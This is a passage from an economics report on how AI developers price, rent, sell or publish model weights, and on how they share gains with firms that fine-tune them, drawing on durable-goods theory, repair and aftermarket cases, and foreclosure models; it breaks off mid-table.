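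Renters also have no reason to wait for a better deal, since each month's payment covers only that month's use. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (Watkins, 2026) describes "model-year" pricing, in which older capabilities get cheaper while the newest stay expensive. A firm that expects this can rent today and switch next year.

However, renting only protects market power that a developer already has. MIT Sloan regards high markups on closed models as almost inevitable because few firms supply them. *Up the Stack* predicts that competition will eventually push the price of running models towards cost. Some prices have already fallen. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the input price of its mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Google halved that of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of its launch, as an introductory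 offer. OpenAI did not change the price of its flagship model. This suggests that a developer can rent at a high price where it has no close rival, but gains little from renting elsewhere.

### Copies that anyone can make

Coase's seller loses market power because it can't resist making more units later, whereas a developer that sold copies of its weights would lose it because its customers could make more copies. A copy costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original, so one customer could supply everyone else. In the example, the developer might be paid by only one customer instead of earning 4,500.

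The usual remedies don't help with this. A refund promise or a reputation for steady prices binds only the developer, and other people would be cutting the price. Weights also don't wear out, so customers never need a replacement copy. A licence is more useful, at least against established businesses, so a developer could still sell copies to a few large customers on signed terms. Sellers of weights therefore have trouble keeping their prices up, as sellers of machines do, but the problem is worse for weights and comes from other people's price cuts rather than the seller's own.

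Running a model costs money even when its weights are free. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that hosting a model yourself replaces metered API charges with spending on GPUs, the chips that run it. Suppose that serving a customer in the example costs 10 per period. If a single firm hosts the model, it charges 55 and serves 45 customers in each period, and total surplus over the two periods is 6,075. If the weights are public and many firms host the model, competition lowers the price to 10, 90 customers use the model in each period, and total surplus rises to 8,100.

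This depends on other hosts being available. A small business whose own computers would cost it more than 55 per period benefits from downloadable weights only if another firm will run the model for less than the developer charges. Demirer and colleagues point out that any firm with enough GPUs can host an open model, while a closed model is available only through contracts with its creator. So many users of open models are also renting, but from hosts that compete with one another.

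Users who buy their own hardware face the problem Coase described. *Photons = Tokens* estimates that each new generation of AI chips runs models with about five times the throughput of the last, at a fraction of the cost per token. Birch, which keeps its patients' dictation on its own machines, might reasonably delay buying chips if it expects much better ones next year. Users who rent a model don't have to make that decision.

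### Old models as competitors to new ones

Durable goods already in use limit what a firm can charge for new ones. In 1989 Dennis Carlton and Robert Gertner modelled a merger that turned a competitive industry into a monopoly until new firms entered five periods later. With goods that wore out slowly, the loss to society was 2% of the loss in a similar industry whose products didn't last. Their model assumed that customers could combine several used units into the equivalent of a new one, which is unrealistic for cars. Without that assumption, Waldman and Ari Gerstle put the figure at about 15%, or about 33% if new firms took ten periods to arrive.

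Weights seem closer to Waldman's version, because running ten copies of an old model doesn't generally give the quality of a better one. But anyone can make more copies of a published model, whereas the number of used cars is fixed. Published weights should therefore tightly limit the price of hosted models of similar quality, and limit the price of better models much less. A developer that publishes a strong model also limits what it can later charge for a slightly stronger one.

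This may be partly why firms publish their smaller models and rent out their best ones. Economists have also found that a monopolist worried about new rivals may want to sell some of its output instead of renting all of it. Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990) explain in *The Leasing Monopolist* that a firm that owns the machines its customers use hesitates to start a price war because it would reduce the value of its own property. A firm that has sold its machines doesn't have this worry.

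### Retiring a model that customers have adapted

In theory, renting protects customers from planned obsolescence, because a renter never pays in advance for use that a new version will make less valuable. Renting gives less protection to a customer who has built something on top of the rented product. Alder, which tunes a model on OpenAI's servers, has paid for training examples, tests and software that work with one particular model.

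Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected code changes from public software projects that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 added lines of code, while those with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the tuned version doesn't carry over to the new base model. The fine-tuned group had only 62 projects. A hand-checked subset that also included other complex applications gave lower figures of 224 to 411 lines, but the gap is still wide.

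Among projects that named their new model, only 8% moved to a different provider, and most switched to the retired model's successor. Kim calls retirement "a forced upgrade funnel". If that is right, a provider can retire a model without losing many customers, contrary to the theory about renting. The results may not apply to large companies, since many public projects have nobody depending on them.

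Longer notice might reduce the damage. When Anthropic retired models on 60 to 114 days' notice, about 89% of moves away from them came after the shutdown, compared with about 13% when OpenAI gave a full year's notice for one of its services. The OpenAI service was harder to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

Frequent retirement isn't evidence that providers are spoiling old models on purpose, because old models occupy chips that could run better ones, and competition alone would produce a steady flow of new versions. Grout and Park (2005) point out that nearly all earlier theories of planned obsolescence rely on some monopoly power. In AI, however, Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually held its position for only a few months.

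Birch's model will also fall behind. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a model that is adequate today may be outdated within a few months. But Birch can wait until a newer model is worth the trouble of tuning again, while Alder has to move by a date that OpenAI chooses. Holding a copy therefore protects firms that adapt models against obsolescence better than renting.

### Should the law favour selling?

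Selling produces more total surplus than renting in the example, which might seem a reason for courts to make monopolists sell. An American court did something like this in 1953. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation had more than 75% of the market for shoemaking machines and offered 178 of its 342 types of machine, including the most important, only on lease. The judge ruled against it because features of its leases, including their ten-year terms, discouraged shoemakers from switching to rival machines.

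Coase had not yet published his argument, but the legal scholar Richard Posner later suggested that it might have justified the ban. Wiley and colleagues disagree. They think most of United's leasing was efficient, and that Coase's conjecture has so many exceptions that courts would have to draw arbitrary lines between good and bad leases. They accept that Coase's problem is real but call it "a problem not worth solving".

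The case is a weak precedent for AI because the judge objected to long leases that tied customers in, whereas an API customer can usually stop paying at any time. The cost of moving a tuned model does tie customers in, but a rule on notice periods would deal with that more directly than a ban on renting.

Requiring developers to publish their weights would also be much more drastic than requiring them to sell copies. In the example, selling reduces the firm's profit by 500, while publishing eliminates the whole 5,000 and raises total surplus by 2,500. These figures assume that the model already exists. If it cost 4,800 to train, a developer that could rent it out would make 200 and build it. A developer that had to sell it would lose 300, and one that had to give it away would lose the full 4,800. Neither of these last two would build it, so customers would lose the 2,500 they would have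 gained from renting.

That calculation is too pessimistic when a developer earns money indirectly from a release, as Coase's seller could not. According to Xu and colleagues, IBM earns money this way from its Granite models, much as Alibaba does from Qwen. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits when many people build on its models, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). A developer with such income can give its weights away and still make a profit. For a developer without it, the theory still applies, and hosting is the easier way to recover the cost of training.

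## Control over repair, parts and modification of sold products

Makers of cars, tractors, printers and photocopiers keep some control over what buyers do with their machines for years after the sale, and economists disagree about whether this hurts the buyers. A product's aftermarket is the market for repairs, parts, upgrades and modifications once someone owns it. Fine-tuning another firm's model resembles aftermarket work, so these disputes offer some evidence about the possible effects of developer control.

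### Parts, contracts, locks and patents

The simplest method for controlling repair is to refuse to sell spare parts to independent repairers, as Kodak did with its copiers. The printer maker Lexmark tried three other methods on a single product.

Lexmark sells toner cartridges, and other firms refill the empty ones and sell them for less. To discourage this, Lexmark let customers either pay full price with no conditions or get about 20% off by signing a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip in each discounted cartridge blocked reuse. The refillers got around the chip, and they had never signed the contract, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement.

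In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells the item, whatever conditions the buyer accepted. This rule is called patent exhaustion. Lexmark could still enforce its contracts against the customers who had signed them, but suing individual printer owners over empty cartridges is commercially unattractive.

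The judges treated licences differently from sales. A licence gives permission to make or sell an invention, and the patent owner can make that permission as narrow as it likes. A company that wants lasting control therefore has a reason to avoid selling its products.

Manufacturers can use software locks to restrict repair and modification without suing anyone. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes "tethered" goods, which depend on contracts and data services that the maker still controls. American copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with exemptions such as one for owners who remove software from their own tablets. Distributing tools for breaking locks remains illegal even when using them is lawful.

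AI is making software locks easier to break. On a benchmark of reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates without its source code), GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at a cost of about $13.50 per program. Locks may soon give makers little protection on products that owners physically hold.

Owners can't unlock a function that runs on the maker's servers. When Weber shut down the servers for its June smart ovens in September 2026, owners lost remote control and live video. Volunteers are restoring some of these functions by having each owner open the oven and install a small server inside it.

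### Kodak's copiers

In the 1980s, independent firms competed with Kodak to service its copiers and its micrographic equipment, which stores documents on film. Kodak then limited the independent firms' supply of parts, and sold parts to equipment owners only if the owners agreed not to use those firms. According to *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v* (2012), eighteen of the firms sued in 1987.

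Kodak argued that it could not exploit anyone because it faced plenty of competition for new machines, and customers would buy from someone else if it overcharged for service. It asked the courts to accept this as a matter of law and end the case without a trial.

In *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the US Supreme Court refused to rule for Kodak without a trial. Kodak had argued that competition in equipment sales would stop it from overcharging for service, but there was no evidence that its equipment sales fell after it raised service prices. The Court gave two plausible reasons: buyers might struggle to estimate the lifetime cost of service before they bought, and owners might find it expensive to change brands. One customer, CSC, had built software around its Kodak machines. The plaintiffs said that rewriting it would cost several hundred thousand dollars, and that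 converting data and retraining staff would cost hundreds of thousands more.

There was also evidence that Kodak controlled nearly all of the parts for its machines and 80% to 95% of the service. The Court decided only that the independents deserved a trial, which they later won. Dissenting judges worried that the ruling would lead to many lawsuits, and service firms did sue several other equipment makers.

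### Competition for the first sale

Kodak's argument rests on the sound idea that a company expecting to make money on service will cut the price of its machines to win customers, and that its rivals will do the same. If competition is strong enough, the discount on the machine makes up for whatever buyers later overpay for service. This is roughly why printers are cheap and ink is expensive.

In 1995 the economist Carl Shapiro concluded that serious or lasting harm from monopolised aftermarkets was likely to be rare, especially where equipment sellers competed strongly. Borenstein, Mackie-Mason and Netz argued the same year that economic theory did not support relying on competition between equipment sellers to control aftermarket prices.

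Cabral (2009), in *Aftermarket Power and Basic Market Competition*, models two sellers competing for a stream of new customers. He assumes that aftermarket power only moves money from customers to sellers, without wasting any. If each customer is worth the same to a seller regardless of how many others the seller has, aftermarket power leaves customers no better or worse off, because sellers cut their initial prices by exactly what they expect to gain later.

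The result changes if the aftermarket becomes more valuable as a seller gains customers, as it does for video games that people play together. Sellers then compete harder for each customer. In Cabral's approximate solution, customers who lose 6 units of benefit in the aftermarket pay 8 units less up front. But the larger seller wins new customers more often, the market becomes more concentrated, and entry becomes less attractive, which a regulator looking only at prices would miss.

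Those who believe that locked-in buyers lose out have to explain why the buyers didn't anticipate the lock-in. Waldman doubts that many were surprised, since the buyers were often sophisticated businesses for which maintenance was a large share of the total cost. They could also have signed long-term service contracts, which were common in these industries.

### How controlling repair could help buyers

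*Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets* (Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman, 2010) goes further, with three models in which a maker can raise welfare by monopolising its aftermarket. In one, customers choose between repairing an old machine and replacing it. *Competition, Monopoly Maintenance, and Consumer Switching Costs* (Morita and Waldman, 2006) develops this model in detail, with new customers arriving in every period. A two-year version with invented numbers shows how it works.

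In a simple example, many firms make equally good machines at a cost of $100 each. After a year, each machine needs a repair, which is equally likely to cost any amount from $0 to $200. The owner can pay for the repair or buy a new machine, and either gives one more year of use. Switching brands costs the owner another $40 in retraining. Every owner wants a working machine in both years, and no maker can commit to next year's prices.

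1. It is efficient to repair a machine when that costs less than $100, and to replace it otherwise.
2. In the second year a rival would charge $100, but switching would cost the owner $40 more. The original maker can therefore charge its own customers $140 for a replacement, and that is its most profitable price.
3. If independent firms do repairs at cost, owners repair anything that costs up to $140. One owner in five has a repair costing between $100 and $140, and wastes an average of $20 by not replacing the machine. That is $4 per customer across all owners.
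4. The maker earns $40 on each replacement, and 30% of its customers buy one, so it expects $12 per customer. Competition forces it to give this back by selling the first machine for $88.
5. Now suppose the maker controls repairs. It can charge $140 in the second year for either a repair or a replacement. Because it collects the same amount either way, it wants to use whichever is cheaper, and it sets a higher price for repairs that would cost it more than $100. Its average cost is $75, so it expects a profit of $65, and competition pushes the first price down to $35.

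| Arrangement | First price | Average payment in second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repair | $88 | $91 | $179 |
| Maker controls repair, and buyers expect it | $35 | $140 | $175 |
| Maker takes control after buyers have paid | $88 | $140 | $228 |

Buyers gain $4 when they know from the start that the maker will control repairs, even though they pay $140 in the second year. Anyone who saw only the service bills would think the arrangement was very bad for buyers.

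The bottom row shows the harm that worried the Court. If the maker closes off independent repair after the sale, buyers pay an average of $49 more than they expected, with no discount to make up for it. The numbers are invented. In this model, the gain comes only from avoiding some bad repair decisions, while an unexpected restriction raises costs for the 70% of owners who would have paid an independent firm for a repair. The other 30% pay $140 for a replacement either way. Kodak tightened its policy after independents had begun servicing its machines, so some owners may well have been in this situation.

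A maker could achieve the same saving without controlling repairs by promising to sell replacements for $100. But Morita and Waldman argue that a maker that had made this promise might skimp on durability, which buyers can't easily check.

Waldman thinks that courts should let a maker control repairs in cases like Kodak's, where changing brands is clearly expensive, and that authorities should hesitate to intervene whenever competition to sell new machines is strong. In an earlier draft, Carlton and Waldman said that their results should make courts cautious. This caution seems reasonable when buyers knew about the policy before they bought, but it is harder to justify when a maker imposes a change on existing owners.

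### Laws that open up repair

Lawmakers have mostly moved to limit manufacturers' control over repair. Supporters of a "right to repair" want makers to supply parts, tools and information to owners and independent repairers. Massachusetts passed such a law for cars in 2012. According to *Right to Repair*, published by the Auto Care Association, a trade body that campaigned for the right to repair, a 2014 agreement required carmakers nationwide to give independent shops the same service information and tools as their own dealers.

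The agreement left out telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly. Massachusetts extended its law to this data in 2020 and the carmakers sued, but a federal judge dismissed their case in February 2025 (Auto Care Association, 2025). New York, Colorado, Minnesota and California have passed their own repair laws, which cover products from farm equipment to consumer electronics.

There is some evidence that right-to-repair laws help small firms. In *The impact of the Massachusetts 2012 right to repair law*, Kahane (2022) used two methods to estimate how many repair shops the state would have had without its law, one of which compared Massachusetts with a blend of other states chosen to resemble it. He found that the law increased both the number of small independent shops and their market share. He did not measure what drivers paid for repairs or new cars.

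Prices matter because makers can respond to the law. Jin, Yang and Zhu (2022), in *Right to Repair*, model a single maker whose product may fail after one period. Owners can pay the maker to repair it, use an independent repairer, buy a new one or buy second-hand. The law makes independent repair cheaper, and what happens next depends on the cost of making the product:

- **Cheap to make:** The maker cuts the price of new units so that people replace broken ones instead of repairing them. Buyers gain, but they throw more away.
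- **Expensive to make:** The maker already repairs its products for free, because this lets it charge more for them. The law changes little.
- **In between:** The maker cuts its price at first. Once independent repair becomes cheap enough, it switches to free repairs and a higher price, and buyers can end up worse off than before the law.

In the middle case the maker can also be worse off, and the environment can be harmed if most of the pollution comes from using the product. The maker may also make the product less durable when it cuts the price and more durable when it raises the price.

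Yang (2023), in *The Strategic Response to the Right to Repair*, writes that when several makers compete, a repair law can shift their rivalry from product prices to repair services, so that product prices and even profits rise. Makers may also lease products instead of selling them. Gulserliler, Atasu and Van Wassenhove (2022) study this possibility in *Business Model Choice under Right-to-Repair*, partly because sharing repair information could help other firms clone a product. Yang reports their finding that a law can push makers of cheap products into leasing, and that these makers can then retire working products early to keep prices high.

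These results are theoretical, and Kahane's study doesn't test them. They show that lawmakers can't judge a repair law by the price of repairs alone, but not that such laws usually backfire, since buyers gain in the first case.

### Modifications that harm other people

Most arguments about repair concern cases where the person who chooses a bad repairer bears most of the harm. The consultancy Analysis Group reports one speaker as saying that safety and cybersecurity risks can extend to other people and vary a lot between products. Most right-to-repair laws exempt medical devices, partly because a badly repaired scanner could expose patients to unnecessary radiation.

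Tampering with vehicle emissions is a closer analogy to harmful fine-tuning, because the owner wants the change and it harms other people. The owner of a diesel pickup can pay a tuner to remove the exhaust filter and reprogram the engine's computer. The truck may gain power and need less maintenance, while people nearby breathe more soot and nitrogen oxides.

The US Clean Air Act puts duties on both engine makers and tuners. Makers must show that their engines meet emissions limits before selling them, and must guarantee the emissions equipment for a set period. If an owner could easily adjust a setting that affects emissions, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can test the engine across the setting's range, which gives makers a reason to seal the setting.

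Nobody may remove or disable a car's emissions controls, or sell or fit a part if one of its main effects is to defeat them. Other tuning is legal. California's regulator approves modified parts when their makers show that the parts don't push emissions over the limits, so a tuner can sell a faster engine without the carmaker's permission.

The ban has not stopped tampering. In 2020 EPA enforcement staff estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade. Over their lifetimes, these trucks would emit 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles. EPA compared the effect on air quality to adding more than nine million legal diesel pickups to the roads. The estimate is approximate because it relied on evidence from the agency's investigations, but it suggests that a small share of owners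 can cause a large share of the pollution.

Leaving everything to the maker would not have solved the problem either. Volkswagen controlled the software in its diesel cars and used it to reduce emissions during official tests but not on the road. Regulators exposed this in 2015, with help from outside researchers who had measured the cars' exhaust on the road.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

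None of this research is about AI models, so applying it to them is inference.

A developer that hosts its model has much more control over it than Kodak had over its copiers. Kodak's rivals could open a copier and look for parts elsewhere, but no independent firm can tune a model whose weights it doesn't have. Cheap reverse engineering weakens this control less than it does for cartridges or tablets because, as Mandel and colleagues note about online services generally, sending requests to a server shows what it does but not how. A rival could still use the model's outputs to copy it.

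A developer that publishes weights is in a weaker position than Lexmark, because its customers can copy the product as well as modify it. The ruling against Lexmark probably doesn't cancel licence terms like Meta's, since Meta licenses its weights rather than selling them. But Meta, like Lexmark, may find that many of the people who ignore its terms aren't worth suing.

Shapiro's argument applies only partly to AI. Competition for new customers looks strong, given how often the leading model changes. But copier buyers get compensation through a cheaper machine. API customers don't buy a machine, so any compensation would have to come through cheaper use or tuning. Customers would also have to know what they were agreeing to, and a firm that tuned a model with OpenAI in 2024 had little reason to expect that it would lose access to the service in January 2027.

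Fine-tuning is not really repair, because weights don't wear out. But customers often face a choice like that between repairing and replacing a product, since they can either tune a small model or pay for a larger one. Suppose tuning costs a firm $5,000, and the larger model would cost it $8,000 more in fees but cost the developer only $2,000 more to run. The firm tunes the small model, so society wastes $3,000. A developer that controlled both prices could avoid this waste, and competition might lead it to pass the saving on to customers. But the developer could also withdraw tuning to sell more of its larger model. This is only a possible motive for OpenAI's closure of its tuning service.

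The right-to-repair results do not clearly predict whether a duty to allow fine-tuning would raise or lower the price of models, because they depend on products that break and that owners can resell. The finding about leasing seems more relevant, because an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing to make. A law that gave rights only to people who hold the weights would give developers another reason to host their models. Hosting could also hurt firms that build on those models. *Selling and Leasing Strategies for Durable Goods with Complementary Products* finds that a maker that leases its product has an incentive to raise prices once another firm offers a complementary product, which discourages firms from making such products.

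The emissions rules suggest a way to separate harmful modifications from useful ones without leaving the decision to the developer. A regulator could ban changes that have a specific harmful effect and allow everything else. It could also require developers to test how their models behave after likely changes, much as the EPA can test an engine across its range of settings. OpenAI voluntarily ran a similar test before releasing gpt-oss, by tuning a version of the model for misuse.

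Enforcement would be harder for AI models than for trucks, though. A truck has to use public roads, where an inspector can measure its exhaust, while a modified model can run unseen on a private computer. EPA can also go after businesses that sell tampering kits, but people who strip the safeguards from a model often give the result away anonymously. Each tampered truck does limited damage, so a ban that catches only some offenders is still worth having. If a single modified model could help someone cause a disaster, catching even most offenders might not be enough.

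## How a developer and the firms that adapt its model divide the gains

When Alder sells its note-taking tool, doctors pay partly for OpenAI's model and partly for Alder's work on it. How the two firms divide that money affects how much each invests. A developer that takes too large a share can earn less overall, because the firms that adapt its model then put less work into it.

### A bargain over revenue

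Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat the problem as a game between a developer and an adapter, the firm that specialises the model for one use. It has three steps:

1. The two firms agree on the developer's share of the revenue, *δ*. The adapter keeps the rest, 1 − *δ*.
2. The developer builds a general model and pays for it.
3. The adapter fine-tunes the model to improve it further, and pays for that.

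Revenue depends on how well the finished product performs. Each firm's payoff is its share of the revenue minus its own costs, and both get nothing if they can't agree. In the researchers' illustration, the developer takes 80% of the revenue and builds a model with a performance of 21, and the adapter raises it to 25. If the product earns 25, the developer receives 20 and the adapter 5, before costs.

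Each firm pays all of its own costs but receives only part of the revenue. An adapter that keeps 20% of the revenue will spend another dollar on tuning only if that brings in at least $5.

Suppose a developer can build a model that brings in revenue of *a* at a cost of *a*²/200, and an adapter can add revenue of *x* at a cost of *x*²/600, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The developer receives a share *δ* of the total revenue and the adapter receives the rest. Each firm invests until the cost of a little more performance equals its share of the extra revenue, so the developer chooses *a* = 100*δ* and the adapter chooses *x* = 300(1 − *δ*). The table gives the results in the same units.

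| Developer's share | Revenue from the developer's work | Revenue from the adapter's work | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 180 | 80 | 78 | 158 |
| 60% | 60 | 120 | 90 | 48 | 138 |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | 80 | 22 | 102 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The developer earns the most with a 60% share. With 80%, it earns no more than it would with 40%, and the adapter loses most of its profit. Laufer and colleagues look for Pareto-optimal agreements, in which neither firm can do better without the other doing worse. If each firm's profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the developer's share grows, these are the agreements between the share that is best for the developer and the one that is best for the adapter, provided both firms do better than with no deal. Here the adapter does best when the developer's share is zero, so the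 Pareto-optimal shares run from just above zero to 60%.

The split the firms choose within that range depends on their bargaining power or on a principle they both accept. Maximising total profit would give the developer 25%, and maximising the worse-off firm's profit would give it about 39%. Total profit would be 200 if each firm invested with the whole revenue in mind, but even the split that maximises total profit yields only about 163.

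Laufer and colleagues also study a developer that deals with many adapters, and find that each adapter does one of three things. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it unchanged, and abstainers don't adopt it. For a wide range of costs and revenues, an adapter's choice can be predicted from what it would earn by selling the model unchanged and from the cost and return of a first small improvement. So a developer that raises its share may turn some contributors into free-riders, which still pay the developer but don't improve the model.

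In this model, adapters have some bargaining power because they can refuse a deal, which would leave the developer with fewer markets or, if there is only one adapter, with no product. Alder has much less because OpenAI posts a price per token and doesn't negotiate with small customers. A token price works a little like a revenue share, since Alder pays more as more doctors use its tool, but OpenAI can change the price later.

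### Hold-up

The bargain above assumes that both firms keep to their agreement. If they don't, one firm can invest and the other can then demand better terms, which economists call "hold-up".

Suppose the firms in the example agree that the developer gets 40% of revenue. The adapter spends $54,000 on improvements that work only with this developer's model, and the product earns $220,000. The developer now demands 80%. The adapter's share falls from $132,000 to $44,000, which leaves it with a $10,000 loss. It still accepts, because if it left it would lose the whole $54,000. The developer's profit rises from $80,000 to $168,000.

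An adapter that foresees the change in terms will expect to keep only 20% and invest accordingly, so the developer will earn the $80,000 in the table's 80% row. It would have earned $90,000 if it could have committed to taking 60%. The power to change the terms later therefore costs the developer $10,000, much as the power to cut prices later costs Coase's landowner money.

An adapter's exposure depends on how much of its work it could take elsewhere. Alder could upload its training examples to another provider, but it couldn't move the tuned model, which stops working when OpenAI retires the base model. Retirement can also push customers towards higher prices. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), the replacement that OpenAI recommends for GPT-5 mini costs $1.00 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5.00 per million output tokens, up from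 $2.00. This increase looks like hold-up, but it is a less serious problem than the lost tuning work because OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Luna for less than half the price of GPT-5 mini, and Luna may be good enough for many customers.

Adapters can protect themselves by using several providers or signing long contracts. A developer can also reassure them by publishing its weights, since it then cannot take the model back.

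### Two adapters that depend on one provider

Alder's rivals may be tuning models from the same provider. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that serves two competing adapters. Each adapter pays to clean its own data, pays the provider a fee to tune a model on that data, and then pays to use the model. Cleaning data can take a lot of work. A team of lawyers and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 questions for the legal assistant CoCounsel.

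The three economists ask which government policies would make the adapters' customers better off.

| Policy | Real example | Effect on consumers | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More price competition | Making firms show full prices upfront | Helps only if computing or data cleaning is expensive | Adapters can gain; the provider can gain or lose |
| More quality competition | Banning misleading claims about AI products | Always helps | Provider gains, adapters lose |
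| Computing subsidies | Beijing's 100 million yuan a year for firms offering AI model services | Helps only if computing and data cleaning are cheap | Provider and adapters can both gain |

Price competition can backfire because it reduces what an adapter earns from improving its product. Consider a simplified example in which an adapter has 1,000 customers and tuning would make its product worth $100 more to each of them. With little competition, the adapter could charge $80 more for the tuned version, so each customer would gain $20. A new rule on price comparison then saves every customer $15, but the adapter can now charge only $40 more for a tuned product. If tuning costs between $40,000 and $80,000, the adapter would have tuned before the rule but won't afterward, and each customer gains $15 instead of $20.

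If tuning costs $50,000, the adapter tunes the model without the rule but not with it. With the rule, customers save $15 but lose an improvement worth $20 to them. If tuning costs $200,000, the adapter won't tune the model in either case, so customers save $15 and lose nothing.

Costs have the opposite effect on whether a subsidy works. Without the price rule, a $50,000 public subsidy would persuade the same adapter to tune a model if tuning costs $100,000, but not if it costs $200,000.

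Competition on quality leads both adapters to tune the model more. Customers get better products and the provider collects more in fees, but each adapter matches the other's improvements, so neither gains much of an advantage. This is probably why this competition leaves adapters worse off.

These results also mean that the right policy can change as computing gets cheaper. Qian and colleagues find that cheaper computing benefits consumers and the provider but may hurt adapters. Rules that encourage price competition may then stop helping consumers, and subsidies may start to help.

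Their measure leaves out what subsidies cost taxpayers. In the $100,000 case, the $50,000 subsidy gives customers $20,000 and the adapter $30,000, so society gains nothing overall. Their model also has only one provider. Adapters that can tune an open-weight model on their own computers could avoid the provider's fees, which would probably weaken all of these effects.

### Using fine-tuning to charge different prices

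A provider would like to charge more to customers who value its model more, but it can't tell who they are. *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) shows how a monopolist can get customers to sort themselves by how much they value the model.

In their model, the quality of a customer's results depends on the tokens it sends to the AI model, gets back and uses for tuning. Each kind of token makes the others more useful, so tuning is worth most to customers with many valuable tasks. In the main version, they can reduce a customer's whole list of tasks to a single score.

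The monopolist offers a menu of plans, each with an upfront fee and a price per token. Customers with high scores choose a large fee and a low token price, while those with lower scores choose a smaller fee and a higher token price. In the economists' main example, scores run from 0 to 1 and every token costs the provider 0.125 to process. The table shows the shares of customers, and the prices for one typical customer in each group, calculated from their formulas.

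| Customer's score | Share of customers | What they buy | Upfront fee | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 56% | Nothing | None | None |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 33% | Use of the standard model | 0.08 (at a score of 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Above 0.67 | 11% | Use of a tuned model | 0.46 (at a score of 0.9) | 0.13 |

If the provider charged only its processing costs, every customer would buy something and 25% would tune a model. The monopolist makes tuning less attractive to the middle group because, if it offered them a generous plan, its best customers would choose that plan too.

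Real prices look somewhat like this. In January 2025 OpenAI charged more per token for a tuned model than for the standard one. Bergemann and colleagues point out that tuning shouldn't make a model more expensive to run, because it doesn't change the model's size. Part of the price difference could still reflect costs, since a provider may have to keep a tuned model ready for a single customer who rarely uses it.

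Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin have since revised their theory. In *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, updated March 2026), the customer commits to spend a set amount and divides it among types of token, all priced at cost. They also add competition from open-source models, which changes how much customers use and which customers the leading provider serves.

Charging different prices can also bring in customers that a single price would exclude. The charity in the earlier example would pay $40 for a tuned model, so it went without one when the developer charged everyone $60. A developer that could offer the charity a lower price would serve it. Charging different prices requires control over the model, because customers who could tune and run their own copies would have no reason to pay extra.

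### When poor service for rivals pays

Providers often sell finished products as well as access to their models. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, competes with other firms' tools that run on OpenAI's models. This may give OpenAI a reason to serve those firms badly. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses control over a needed input to weaken its rivals in another market.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) examines when a provider would disadvantage rivals that use its model by means other than raising its prices. The provider could give them slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features than its own product gets. Rivals would find this harder to detect and prove than a price increase.

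Suppose a provider makes $12 a month from each user of its own coding tool, and $2 a month in fees from each user of a rival's tool. It slows its service to the rival, and 1,000 of the rival's users leave. If 300 of them switch to the provider's tool, the provider gains $3,600 a month and loses $2,000 in fees. If only 100 switch and the others choose tools that run on another developer's model, it gains $1,200 and loses $2,000. Slowing the service is profitable only if more than one in six of the departing users switch to the provider's tool.

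Besanson's model has the same trade-off. The provider gives its own product better service than it gives its rivals when

*α* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × *ρ* × *η* ÷ *q*

On the left, *α* is how much a product's quality depends on the underlying model, *m* is the provider's profit margin on its own product, and *S* and *s* are the market shares of that product and of each rival. On the right, *p* is the price rivals pay for access, *ρ* is the chance that a rival enters the market, *η* is how strongly entry depends on good service, and *q* is the service rivals get. The gap in service is wider when the provider's own product is more profitable, and narrower when rivals pay more for access or can leave more easily. A cap on access prices could therefore make rivals' service worse.

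A gap in service doesn't prove sabotage, because the provider also has an ordinary reason to improve its own product. That reason accounts for the 1 − *S* on the left, and the motive to weaken rivals accounts only for *s*. If the provider has 40% of the market and each rival has 2%, the ordinary reason is 30 times as strong as the motive to weaken rivals.

Besanson also estimates the gap for real firms, at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI on a scale from 0 to 1, but these estimates deserve little weight. Besanson describes many of the inputs as judgments, and the estimates don't follow from the formula, because with the listed inputs the gap can't exceed about 0.08 for Google or 0.09 for OpenAI, whatever their market shares.

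Foreclosure can also develop over time. A provider might serve everyone equally at first, then let its service to rivals decline once they have built their products around its model, stopping just short of the point where they would leave. This is hold-up again, except that the provider worsens its service instead of raising its price.

Another method is to keep the best model for selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually strong at cybersecurity, to about 12 partners. Besanson accepts that safety can justify such limits. To tell real safety measures from foreclosure, a regulator could require the provider to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable need and state the conditions for a wider release. Besanson writes that Anthropic had met these requirements. Its partners included its competitors Google and Microsoft.

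### Predictions that nobody has properly tested

Besanson's model leads to six predictions that an outsider could check.

| Prediction | What to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
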